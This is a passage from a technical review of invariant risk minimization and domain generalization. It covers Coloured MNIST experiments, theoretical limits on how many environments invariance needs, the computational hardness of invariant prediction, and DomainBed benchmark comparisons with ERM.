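1. Each image gets a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. The label flips with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
3. A colour code starts equal to the final label and flips with probability p. The image becomes red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

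Only p, the probability that the colour disagrees with the label, differs between environments. It is 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. A rule based on colour alone is therefore 85% accurate on average in training but only 10% accurate in testing, while a rule based on the digit's shape alone is 75% accurate in every environment. The label noise is essential because without it a network could reach zero training error from shape alone.

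Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks and averaged over ten runs.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (as IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

IRM's accuracy is 17 percentage points lower in training than that of empirical risk minimisation, but 50 points higher in testing. Its test accuracy is within about six points of that of a network with no access to the colour.

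The comparison is biased towards IRM, however. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the settings for IRMv1, including τ, came from a random search that selected for accuracy in the test environment, while the settings for ERM were arbitrary. That selection would be impossible if the test environment were unknown. The result is also unstable. When Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, repeated the experiment, IRM's test accuracy averaged 63% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points.

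Two simpler remedies do not work here. The first minimises the risk in the worst training environment instead of the average risk, and it gave Ahuja and colleagues a test accuracy of only 15%. Arjovsky and colleagues had explained why this fails. Under mild conditions, the solution also satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising some weighted average of the environments' risks. Colour agrees with the label at least 80% of the time in any mixture of the training environments, so it always predicts the label better than shape does. The second remedy aligns features across environments, as domain-adversarial networks do. About half the images are red in every environment, so a representation that keeps only the colour is already aligned, although its joint error λ* between training and test data is 0.95. Aligning the features separately within each class would exclude colour, as Arjovsky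 and colleagues note, but that method can fail when the mix of digits changes between environments.

### Two bits instead of an image

Kamath and colleagues reduced Coloured MNIST to a problem small enough to solve exactly. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shape bit X₁ is a copy of Y that flips with probability α, and the colour bit X₂ is a copy of Y that flips with probability β. An environment is a pair (α, β). In Coloured MNIST, the training environments are (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), and the test environment is (0.25, 0.9). The loss is half the squared error, and a predictor is four numbers, one for each combination of the two bits.

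ERM outputs the mean label for each combination of X₁ and X₂ in the pooled training data. To solve IRM, Kamath and colleagues computed the mean label for every group of combinations that a representation could merge, and checked which of these means depend on β. With any two training environments, only two predictors are invariant, the constant 0 and (1 − 2α)X₁. The second has the lower risk and equals 0.5X₁ when α = 0.25.

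| X₁ (shape) | X₂ (colour) | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.31 | 0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.89 | −0.5 |

The sign of ERM's output always follows the colour. In the test environment, ERM's predictions are wrong 90% of the time and its loss is 0.985, about twice the 0.5 from always outputting 0. IRM's loss is 0.375, the same as in training. The linear relaxation, meaning IRMv1 with an infinitely large τ, finds the same predictor as IRM, so the simplifications don't worsen the result on this problem.

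### Where the linear relaxation fails

Kamath and colleagues then made the shape more reliable. They trained on (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25) and tested on (0.1, 0.9). Shape is now the stronger signal even in training, so the problem should be easier.

| | ERM | Full IRM | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for X₁ = +1, X₂ = +1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Output for X₁ = +1, X₂ = −1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
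| Loss at (0.1, 0.2) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss at (0.1, 0.25) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test loss at (0.1, 0.9) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The relaxation depends on colour more than ERM does and has a higher test loss. The shape determines the sign of all three predictors' outputs, so they all have 90% accuracy in every environment, but their confidence is wrong.

The reason lies in what the penalty measures. For this loss, a predictor f has zero penalty in an environment when E[f²] = E[fY]. Take f = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, and write a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β for the correlations of the two bits with the label. The condition becomes

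w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab = w₁a + w₂b.

It has to hold for two different values of b, so the terms containing b must match on their own: 2w₁w₂a = w₂. One way to achieve this is w₂ = 0, which gives the two invariant predictors, with w₁ = 0 or w₁ = a. But w₂ can also be non-zero, if

w₁ = 1/(2a) and w₂ = ±√(½ − 1/(4a²)).

With a = 0.8, these weights are 0.625 and ±0.331, and the plus sign gives the relaxation's outputs in the table. The square root is real only when a² is at least ½, so the extra solutions appear only when α is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. Coloured MNIST has α = 0.25, so the original experiment did not run into them. Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, derived this after Kamath and colleagues had found the failure numerically.

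The extra predictor is not invariant, as the mean labels show.

| Output | Mean label, β = 0.2 | Mean label, β = 0.25 | Mean label, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

In both training environments, the higher output is slightly too high and the lower one is too low. A classifier that could adjust the two separately would correct both, by different amounts in each environment, so the predictor violates IRM's constraint. The IRMv1 penalty only measures the effect of multiplying both outputs by the same factor. This would improve one output and worsen the other, and the two effects cancel exactly.

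Adding more training environments with β below about 0.28 would not help, because the extra predictor would still be the relaxation's solution. A predictor that has zero penalty at two values of β has zero penalty at all of them, and the extra predictor has a lower training loss than 0.8X₁ in every such environment. Raising τ does not help either, since it moves the solution steadily from ERM's predictor towards the relaxation's and increases its dependence on colour. The same kind of failure occurs with the logistic loss when α is below 0.077.

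Real networks showed the effect less sharply. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with 100 random settings for each method, using the squared loss. On the original problem, IRMv1 clearly beat ERM in test loss, but choosing the network with the best training objective would have given one notably worse than a constant output of 0. On the harder case, the two methods did about equally well, whereas the exact IRMv1 solution would do worse than ERM. The networks had to learn from finite samples and did not necessarily reach the minimum of the objective.

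Ahuja and colleagues had already proposed a method that does not restrict w to linear classifiers. It trains a separate classifier for each environment and predicts with their average. It updates the classifiers in turn, each to reduce the risk in its own environment. In a Nash equilibrium, changing one classifier alone cannot reduce its environment's risk. They prove that the equilibria give exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of classifiers in the class also belong to the class. On Coloured MNIST the simpler version of this method reached 60% test accuracy, with a standard deviation of under 3 points. But the updates are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. In practice the accuracy oscillated as dependence on colour rose and fell, and Ahuja and colleagues stopped training at a low point, using a threshold they set by looking at the accuracy curve.

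Even an exact solution of IRM can be the wrong choice when several invariant predictors exist. Kamath and colleagues construct environments with two invariant predictors, 0.3X₁ and 0.3X₂. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The second has a slightly lower loss in some environments, but its worst-case loss approaches 0.5, no better than always predicting 0. If the second has the lower loss in all the training environments, IRM picks it. This can happen because the constraint keeps the meaning of the features constant across environments but allows the risk to change.

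### Finite samples

These calculations use exact probabilities. A learner has only samples, in which the shape might agree with the label 75.5% of the time in one environment and 74.5% in another. Usually, no informative predictor is then exactly invariant.

Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three training environments, (0.25, 0.1), (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.3), from which both IRM and its relaxation learn the right predictor. When they change the numbers slightly to (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302), to imitate sampling error, the relaxation outputs 0 for every input. IRMv1 with a moderate τ behaves almost as it does with the exact probabilities, but as τ grows it switches abruptly to the zero predictor.

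So τ must be large enough to suppress the spurious feature and small enough to tolerate sampling error. It could in theory grow with the sample size, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it. They suggested relaxing the constraint so that w only has to be within some ε of optimal in each environment, but left open how to implement this in practice.

### IRM in 2026

Researchers still use IRMv1, mostly where they can control the environments. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, applied it to text classification. They planted misleading cues in three datasets, each in three ways: the label generated the cue, a hidden cause produced both, or the selection of examples linked them. The cue's correlation with the label differed in strength between two training environments and reversed in the test data. IRMv1 beat ERM on the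 test data in all nine combinations, by 7 to 58 percentage points, but scored 2 to 12 points lower on data like the training data. In one combination, the models predicted whether readers would find a book review helpful, and inserted words agreed with the label 70% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and never in the test data. ERM scored 12% on the test data and IRMv1 scored 67%.

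They also tried a naturally occurring cue, the association between gender and profession in short biographies. They resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of one training environment and 80% of the other, and reversed the association in the test data. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% with ERM to 79% with IRMv1. The gain was much smaller when the cue was the name of a film actor in a review. With τ = 10, accuracy rose only from 73.9% to 74.5%. With τ = 100, the classifier became much less sensitive to misleading names, but its accuracy fell to 70.4%.

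These results show that IRMv1 can remove a known cue when the environments expose it. They provide little evidence about the failure in the two-bit environments, partly because that failure affects confidence and not accuracy. Grunenwald and colleagues also deliberately flipped 20% of the labels in the experiments where the label generated the cue, and 25% in the biographies, so the stable signal was far less reliable than it must be for the failure to occur. They report that in earlier work on language, IRM had limited benefit when the environments were existing genres of text, and did better when researchers built the environments around a known bias.

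Lopez-Paz (2026), another of IRM's inventors, defends the principle in *Against All Likelihood* but accepts that there was only limited evidence that IRM improves on ERM, and gives two reasons. A label carries too few bits of information to pin down an invariant mechanism, and the optimisation is so hard that researchers resorted to approximations such as IRMv1. Lopez-Paz proposes applying the idea to language models. The user would have a model answer the same question from several perspectives, such as those of different medical specialists, and then have it extract what the answers share. The written reasoning might reveal a spurious feature that a label alone would not. The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and Lopez-Paz notes that different prompts to one model are not independent sources, because the answers can share errors from its training data.

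### A theory without an architecture

The definition of IRM allows Φ to be any function of the input, and Kamath and colleagues make the same assumption in their exact solutions. The problem and its solution are therefore the same for a convolutional network and a fully connected one if both can represent the four outputs. Arjovsky and colleagues treat architecture separately. They describe IRM as a way to discover unknown invariances from data, whereas a designer uses convolution to impose a known one.

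In practice the representation is always restricted. Grunenwald and colleagues used a pre-trained language model, DistilBERT, to turn each text into 768 features, kept the model fixed, and trained only a linear layer on top. IRMv1's results depended on features learned in pre-training. The researchers chose this design so that ERM and IRMv1 would differ only in their objectives, and they warn that the results may not carry over to networks in which all the weights are trained.

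Kamath and colleagues also found signs that the architecture matters. Besides the standard network, they trained one that processes the greyscale image and the overall colour in separate branches and combines them only near the output. With this network, the failure of IRMv1 relative to ERM was more apparent, and it was clearest when they swapped the roles of the two features, so that colour's relation to the label was stable and shape's varied. In the two-bit theory, this swap only exchanges the names X₁ and X₂, and the choice of network does not appear.

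## How many environments invariance needs, and what it costs to compute

In the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, colour is the only feature whose relation to the label varies, and two training environments are enough for IRM to exclude it. Photographs have many such features, including background, lighting and camera type. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments IRM needs in a simple model with any number of varying features.

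### The Gaussian model

Their model generates each example in four steps:

1. The label y is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise.
2. The invariant features z_c equal yμ_c plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ_c².
3. The environmental features z_e equal yμ_e plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ_e².
4. The learner receives the input x = f(z_c, z_e) and the label, but not the features themselves.

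Only μ_e and σ_e² change between environments. The mixing function f represents the process that turns an animal and its background into pixels. It must be injective, meaning that different features never produce the same input, so that some representation can recover the features. The number of environmental features is d_e, and the number of training environments is E.

The best classifier that uses only z_c is the same in every environment. It is linear, with weights 2μ_c/σ_c², and Rosenfeld and colleagues call it the optimal invariant predictor. They assume unlimited data from each training environment, so any failure comes from the objective, not sampling error.

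### The linear threshold

Suppose that f and the representation Φ are both linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRM then finds the optimal invariant predictor if E is greater than d_e. If E is d_e or less, a predictor that uses environmental features scores better on the IRM objective.

To see why, suppose there is one invariant feature with μ_c = 1 and two environmental features, z₁ and z₂. All variances are 1 and the two labels are equally common. The best weight on a feature is twice its mean for label +1, divided by its variance. The sum z₁ + z₂ has variance 2, so its best weights are as follows.

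| Environment | Means of z₁ and z₂ | Best weight on z₁ + z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 2 and 1 | 3 |
| Training 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| Training 3 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Test | −2 and −1 | −3 |

With only the first two training environments, the representation (z_c, z₁ + z₂) satisfies IRM's constraint, because weights of 2 and 3 are optimal in both. It predicts 99% of the labels correctly, compared with 84% for z_c alone, so IRM selects it, but its accuracy in the test environment is 7%. The representation no longer satisfies the constraint when the third training environment is added.

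No other combination can replace it. A feature w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ has the same best weight in two environments only if it has the same mean in both. The first two environments give the equation 2w₁ + w₂ = w₁ + 2w₂, which holds whenever w₁ = w₂. The third adds 2w₁ + w₂ = w₁ + w₂, so both weights must be 0. In general, E environments give E − 1 equations for d_e unknowns, so a non-zero solution exists whenever E is at most d_e. With 100 environmental features and five environments, IRM's constraint permits a representation that keeps 96 independent combinations of them.

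When the noise variances differ, the stated threshold is slightly too low, and the proof relies on a condition that cannot hold with exactly d_e + 1 environments. For example, suppose an invariant feature z_c has mean 1 and variance 1, and an environmental feature z_e has mean 2 and variance 3 in one environment and mean 1 and variance 1 in the other. The combination 2.41z_c + z_e has a best weight of 1 in both environments and predicts the label better than z_c does, even though E = 2 and d_e = 1 meet the stated threshold. One more environment is generally enough to exclude such solutions.

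Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold on simulated data with three invariant and six environmental features. A predictor could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features and 99.8% using the environmental ones. They trained IRM five times and then reversed the environmental means. With six or fewer environments, IRM did about as badly as ERM, though it occasionally succeeded with exactly six. With more than six, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. But training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned the penalty weight and learning rate carefully.

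Arjovsky and colleagues had already shown that more than d − r + d/r environments in general position are sufficient, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features that Φ extracts. With r = 3, this condition would require at least ten environments if the nine features of the simulation were the inputs, and at least 520 if a linear f spread those features over 392 pixels. The threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues is the same in both cases because it depends only on the hidden environmental features. They also prove that IRM fails below their threshold, whereas the earlier condition left open what happens with fewer environments than it requires.

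*Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) notes that with a single environment, the constraint has no effect and IRM is the same as ERM. Two environments can still leave it ambiguous which features are invariant, even when there are very few features. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) reports simulations with two input features and 200 examples per environment. With two environments, two different sets of features were both invariant, and the estimated probabilities peaked at both. Only one peak remained when a third environment was added.

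### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

If the representation is non-linear, we can no longer work out how many environments invariance needs by counting equations. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that almost satisfies the invariance constraint for any number of training environments but still relies on environmental features in new environments.

With 100 environmental features of variance 1, a typical point lies about 10 units from its mean. A representation can output only z_c inside balls of radius 14 around each training mean μ_e and its opposite −μ_e (the mean for label −1). Outside the balls, it outputs both z_c and z_e, and the classifier uses the weights that ERM would learn. At most about four training points in a million fall outside the balls, so the resulting predictor matches the optimal invariant predictor on nearly all the training data.

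The gradient penalty does little to discourage this predictor, because the penalty is proportional to the square of the fraction of points outside the balls, while the reduction in risk from using more features there is proportional to the fraction itself. For a fixed penalty weight τ and enough environmental features, the objective can therefore be lower for this predictor than for the truly invariant one. With finite data, the number of examples needed to tell the two apart grows exponentially with d_e.

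In a new environment whose mean is far from every ball, nearly all points fall outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. With five training environments, a distance of 44 units from every centre puts over 99.9% of inputs outside. If the environmental features also point strongly enough towards the wrong label, the error rate exceeds 97%, assuming that ERM's weights on those features work reasonably well in each training environment. Exactly reversing the mean of one training environment would not cause this failure, because the points would land in the same balls.

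Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM needs training environments that roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ERM should also do well. They extend the result to several alternatives to IRM, including a penalty on the variance of the risk across environments.

However, this proves only that such a predictor exists, not that training a network would find it. The predictor has to change its rule just outside the training data, which the theorem permits because Φ can be any function. Some architectures might strongly favour functions that continue the same rule, but the theoretical model cannot represent that preference.

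### When IRM needs no more data than ERM

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares the two methods with finite samples. It analyses a version of IRM that minimises average loss among predictors whose estimated gradient penalty is below a small limit.

Under covariate shift, ERM and IRM both converge to the right predictor if every environment covers the whole input space. Suppose there are a million candidate predictors, including the right one, and the loss is between 0 and 1. Then about 14,000 examples are enough for ERM to get within 0.1 of the lowest possible risk with 95% confidence, and about 14,600 are enough for IRM, provided the limit on its penalty is not too strict. These figures are upper bounds on the number of examples each method needs, so they suggest but do not prove that neither has a clear advantage.

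The methods differ when the label causes one of the features, or when a hidden variable affects both. ERM then remains biased even with unlimited data. Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM gets within √ε of the ideal coefficients with a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². The proof assumes that:

- the label is a linear function of the causal features plus noise, and the noise is independent of those features and has the same variance everywhere;
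- a linear function of the inputs can recover the causal features;
- the candidates are linear predictors that include the ideal one and exclude any too close to zero;
- the environments differ enough to satisfy the condition of Arjovsky and colleagues with r = 1.

The last assumption requires at least 2d environments for d inputs. For polynomial models of degree p, the required number grows like d^p, so a cubic model with ten inputs could need about a thousand environments. The result therefore describes how much data IRM needs once it has many environments, and is compatible with the linear threshold.

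The experiments used only two training environments, but colour was the only misleading feature. They compared ERM and IRM on the original Coloured MNIST and on new versions that linked colour to the label in different ways, with 1,000 to 60,000 training images. When the link came from selecting which images to keep, the problem was covariate shift and the two methods performed similarly. On the original version, IRM again did much better. IRM also did better when the colour depended on the hidden noise that flips the label, but its error rate there was 45%, compared with 70% for ERM and 50% for guessing.

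### Conditions for worst-case optimality

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a positive result without linear or Gaussian assumptions. They split the input into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and allow every environment in which the distribution of Y given X₁ is the same. X₂ may be related to the label in any way. They prove that every solution of the full IRM problem minimises the risk in the worst of these environments, if four conditions hold for the squared loss:

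1. Every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
2. The training environments together cover every possible value of X₁.
3. The representation has more dimensions than X₁.
4. The density of Y given X₁ is continuous.

For classification with cross-entropy, they replace the fourth condition with the requirement that no value of X₁ determines the label with certainty.

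The first condition is the most demanding. It fails in the Gaussian example with two training environments, where z₁ + z₂ is invariant in both but not in the test environment. Toyota and Fukumizu note that no one has found which training environments would guarantee this condition in their general setting. A designer can meet the third condition by choosing a large enough representation. The theorem also assumes that the learner solves the original IRM problem exactly, so it does not cover IRMv1.

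### Counting environments without invariance

The number of environments also matters to a learner that does not look for invariant features. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume only that some classifier in the class H does reasonably well in every environment. Training environments are drawn at random from a distribution, and the learner aims to keep its error rate below some limit in most new environments drawn from the same distribution.

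The number of environments needed depends on the domain shattering dimension of the class of classifiers, H. With an error limit of 30% and a margin of 4 percentage points, for example, H shatters a set of environments if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some classifier in H has an error below 26% in every environment in the first group and above 30% in every environment in the second. The dimension is the size of the largest set that H can shatter.

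Suppose H contains only two rules for Coloured MNIST, "shape" and "colour". "Shape" is wrong 25% of the time in every environment, and "colour" is wrong with a probability p that depends on the environment. H shatters an environment with p = 0.9, because the error rate of "shape" is below 26% there and that of "colour" is above 30%. Shattering two environments would take four classifiers, and H has only two, so the dimension is 1.

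Dwork and colleagues choose the classifier with the lowest error in its worst training environment. They prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the fraction of new environments in which it exceeds the limit is at most a constant times

(s log² n + log(1/δ)) / n,

where n is the number of training environments and s is the domain shattering dimension. They also prove a lower bound that almost matches, after slightly enlarging the family of environments. For a class of VC dimension V and a margin a, s is at most of order V log(1/a). It can be much smaller, and is 1 if all the environments are similar under a modified version of the divergence that Ben-David and colleagues used.

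In the example, suppose p is 0.9 in 5% of environments and 0.1 or 0.2 in the rest. A learner that has seen only the common kind picks "colour", for the same reason that minimising the worst-case risk failed on the original training environments. Seeing a single environment with p = 0.9 makes it switch, and a sample of 59 environments has a 95% chance of including at least one. The approach needs no theory of which features are invariant, but it cannot protect against a kind of environment too rare to appear in the sample.

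ERM on the pooled data can fail even when the sample is representative. Dwork and colleagues compare a classifier that has 30% error in every environment with one that has no error in half the environments and 50% error in the other half. ERM picks the second because its average error is 25%.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, drop the assumption of random draws, so an adversary may choose both the source and the target environments. Their motivating case is a diagnostic tool trained at large research hospitals and then used on rural patients. No learner can guarantee a low error on an arbitrary target, so they instead seek a classifier that does about as well on the target as the worst classifier in H that passes an error test on every source. In Coloured MNIST with p = 0.1 and 0.2, both "shape" and "colour" would pass if the error limit were 26%, so the guarantee would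 still allow an error of 90% on the test environment.

Even this goal can require many labelled examples. With k sources, the worst-case number is proportional to kV, up to logarithmic factors. If the comparison also includes classifiers that fail the test on a small fraction γ of the sources, V/γ replaces kV. For 1,000 hospitals and γ = 1%, that is about ten times fewer examples. A labelled sample from the target reduces the worst-case number of source examples only if it is almost large enough to learn from on its own.

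*Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) gives a bound for kernel methods that suggests using a larger ridge penalty λ when data are scarce. But the proof multiplies the size of the error by the number of examples without rescaling the stability constant to match, so the bound's dependence on sample size is doubtful. The bound also includes a term for the distance between source and target distributions, and Zheng acknowledges that the learner cannot change it.

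### Finding an invariant set of inputs is NP-hard

Finding the invariant solution can take too much computation, even with enough environments and unlimited data. Invariant causal prediction tests every subset of the inputs, which quickly becomes infeasible as the number of inputs grows. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem in general, unless P = NP.

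Gu and colleagues consider a learner that has the exact covariances of all the inputs with each other and with the label in two environments. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether there is a subset of inputs for which least squares gives the same non-zero coefficients in both. Checking one subset is easy, but a polynomial-time algorithm for the full problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists, but no one has proved that it doesn't.

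The proof translates 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into a question about invariance. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The three variables in a clause have eight possible assignments, and seven of them satisfy it. Gu and colleagues create one input for each of these seven assignments in every clause, then add a single extra input for the whole formula. A formula with 20 clauses therefore gives 141 inputs.

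In the first environment, the inputs are uncorrelated and every coefficient is 1, whatever the subset. In the second, the inputs are correlated so that the coefficients are all 1 only if the subset contains the extra input and exactly one assignment for each clause, and no two of these assignments contradict each other. If one assignment makes A true and another makes A false, for example, their covariance changes the coefficients. Each invariant subset therefore corresponds to exactly one solution of the formula, so finding an invariant subset would solve the formula.

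Gu and colleagues show that the difficulty remains even when there is at most one invariant subset. It also remains when the inputs have few correlations with each other, and when the learner only has to approximate the invariant coefficients to a certain accuracy. By contrast, fast algorithms for selecting a sparse set of inputs can often predict well without finding the exact set.

The theorem is about choosing a subset of inputs, whereas IRM can use any linear combination of them. With two environments, many combinations usually satisfy IRM's constraint, as the Gaussian model showed. So the theorem does not prove that the constraint is hard to satisfy, but a solution that is easy to find may well be spurious.

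### When the search becomes feasible

Gu and colleagues also give conditions under which a fast method works. They assume throughout that the environments are informative enough that any subset of inputs that includes a spurious input correlated with the remaining noise has different coefficients in at least two environments. One of their examples violates this assumption. X₁ causes Y, and X₂ is Y/2 plus noise in one environment and 2Y plus noise in the other. Y and the noise in X₂ both have variance 1. The coefficient for predicting Y from X₂ is then 0.4 in both environments, so X₂ passes the invariance test by coincidence.

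The simplest extra condition is that the truly invariant inputs are uncorrelated with each other in every environment. The learner can then test inputs one at a time. In another of their examples, X₁ again causes Y, while X₂ and X₃ are effects of Y. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. The coefficient falls from 1.33 to 1 for X₂ and from 1.33 to 0.5 for X₃, so only X₁ passes the test.

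A weaker condition allows some correlation. Each truly invariant input has to belong to some invariant subset of at most k inputs, even if the full invariant set is much larger. With 100 inputs and k = 2, there are 5,050 subsets to check instead of about 10³⁰. The method gives each input a weight w_j equal to the smallest variation in predictions across environments among the subsets of that size that contain it. It then minimises

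average squared error + τ · Σⱼ w_j |b_j|,

where b_j is the coefficient of input j. Truly invariant inputs have a weight of 0 and spurious ones have a positive weight. If τ is large enough, the solution is exactly the invariant predictor. A smaller τ keeps some of the spurious inputs, which can improve predictions when the target resembles the sources. For fixed k, the number of subsets to check is polynomial in the number of inputs, and Gu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges as the sample grows.

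A user cannot check the condition directly, because it concerns the set that the method is trying to find. Gu and colleagues used the method with k = 2 to predict the daily stock returns of two property companies from the other stocks in the S&P 100 and the previous day's returns. They trained on two periods of 100 days, tuned the penalties on the next 200 days and tested on four later periods. In the worst test period, the method explained on average 13% of the variance for one company and 5% for the other. The best of four competing methods explained 5% for the first company, and all four did worse than a constant prediction for the second. These results support using the method to make predictions more stable, but they cannot show whether the method found the right inputs, because no one knows the true invariant set for stock returns.

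## Invariance penalties in networks that fit their training data exactly

Most of the results on invariance so far assume exact probabilities or unlimited data. In practice, researchers add invariance penalties to large networks trained on limited data, and these networks can often interpolate, or fit every training example exactly. On benchmarks, the penalties have rarely done much better than ERM.

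### DomainBed

Reported gains over ERM used to be hard to compare because papers differed in their datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed. Both authors had helped invent IRM, so they had no obvious reason to favour ERM.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine methods, including ERM, IRM and domain-adversarial training, on seven image datasets. For each dataset, they hid one environment at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a large convolutional network, on the five datasets of photos and drawings, and trained a smaller network on the two datasets of digits. They tried 20 random settings of each method's learning rate, penalty weight and similar options. They repeated the whole study three times,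 training 45,900 networks in total.

Someone then has to choose one of the 20 networks. In ordinary learning, people usually choose the one with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the same distribution. Here the target data are unavailable, so choosing requires an assumption about how the source and target are related. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for making this choice is incomplete. They tried three rules: accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, accuracy on each training environment left out in turn, and, as an "oracle" unavailable to real users, accuracy on images from the target itself.

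| Method and selection rule | Coloured MNIST | Average of the other six | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, training environments | 52.0% | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| IRM, training environments | 51.8% | 68.4% | 66.0% |
| Domain-adversarial, training environments | 51.5% | 68.9% | 66.4% |
| ERM, oracle | 58.5% | 70.7% | 68.9% |
| IRM, oracle | 70.2% | 69.0% | 69.2% |
| Domain-adversarial, oracle | 58.3% | 69.8% | 68.2% |

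No method beat ERM's overall average by more than one point under any selection rule. ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, scoring 85.7% on PACS, for example, against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning were responsible, and note that other methods might also gain from these changes.

IRM's small lead under oracle selection comes entirely from Coloured MNIST. When the hidden environment has the colours reversed, a network that relies on colour scores higher on held-out images from the training environments than one that relies on shape. Selecting by accuracy on those images therefore picks the network that relies on colour, even if IRM has produced one that relies on shape. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) attributes much of the drop in published methods' accuracy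 on DomainBed to this effect.

On the other six datasets, IRM performs worse than ERM even with oracle selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in these datasets the environment changes the images but probably not the right label for a given image. A single rule can then be correct in every environment, and ERM may learn it without an invariance penalty.

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

ERM has become a stronger baseline since then. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 paper by Teterwak and colleagues in which ERM++, a further tuned version of ERM, beat all recent specialised methods on DomainBed. Zhu and colleagues reached 98.6% on PACS by using ERM to train only a linear classifier on features from a large version of CLIP, a model pre-trained on captioned images. But CLIP's pre-training data probably include cartoons and sketches,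 so the hidden environment may not have been new to the model.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) kept the pre-trained network fixed so that differences between methods would come from their objectives. IRM and a penalty on differences in risk between environments did not consistently improve on ERM on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home. The paper's own method, which adapts to the causal structure of the data, gained 2 to 4 points on average. But ERM scored only 62.2% on PACS in this set-up, far below what fine-tuning achieved in 2020.

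Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that the usual penalties are too strict. Their network contains several "experts" and a router that decides how much each contributes to a prediction. Training aligns each expert's features only across the environments that the router sends to it. They report gains over strong baselines. With a small transformer, their method averaged 66.2%, against 61.9% for ERM. With ResNet-50, IRM and domain-adversarial training again scored below ERM. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that requiring exact invariance across more environments can reduce, but never increase, the information that the best features carry about the label. This result alone doesn't count against invariance, because the lost information may be spurious, as colour is in Coloured MNIST.

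The evidence for the method in *Geometric Rate–Distortion Invariance for Domain Generalization* (ICML 2026) is harder to judge. The abstract describes it as "competitive with strong DG baselines" on DomainBed. A Chinese news report, 甘 (2026), *新算法实现AI精准跨域判别*, reports that it clearly outperforms mainstream invariance methods with both convolutional and transformer networks. Those methods often do worse than ERM, so this doesn't show that the new method outperforms ERM.

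In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on data that combine video, sound, text or vibration signals. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks and used the training environments to select among them. One of the methods they tested uses gradient reversal, as domain-adversarial networks do.

| Task | ERM | Gradient reversal | Best specialised method | Trained on the target |
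|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (video and sound) | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

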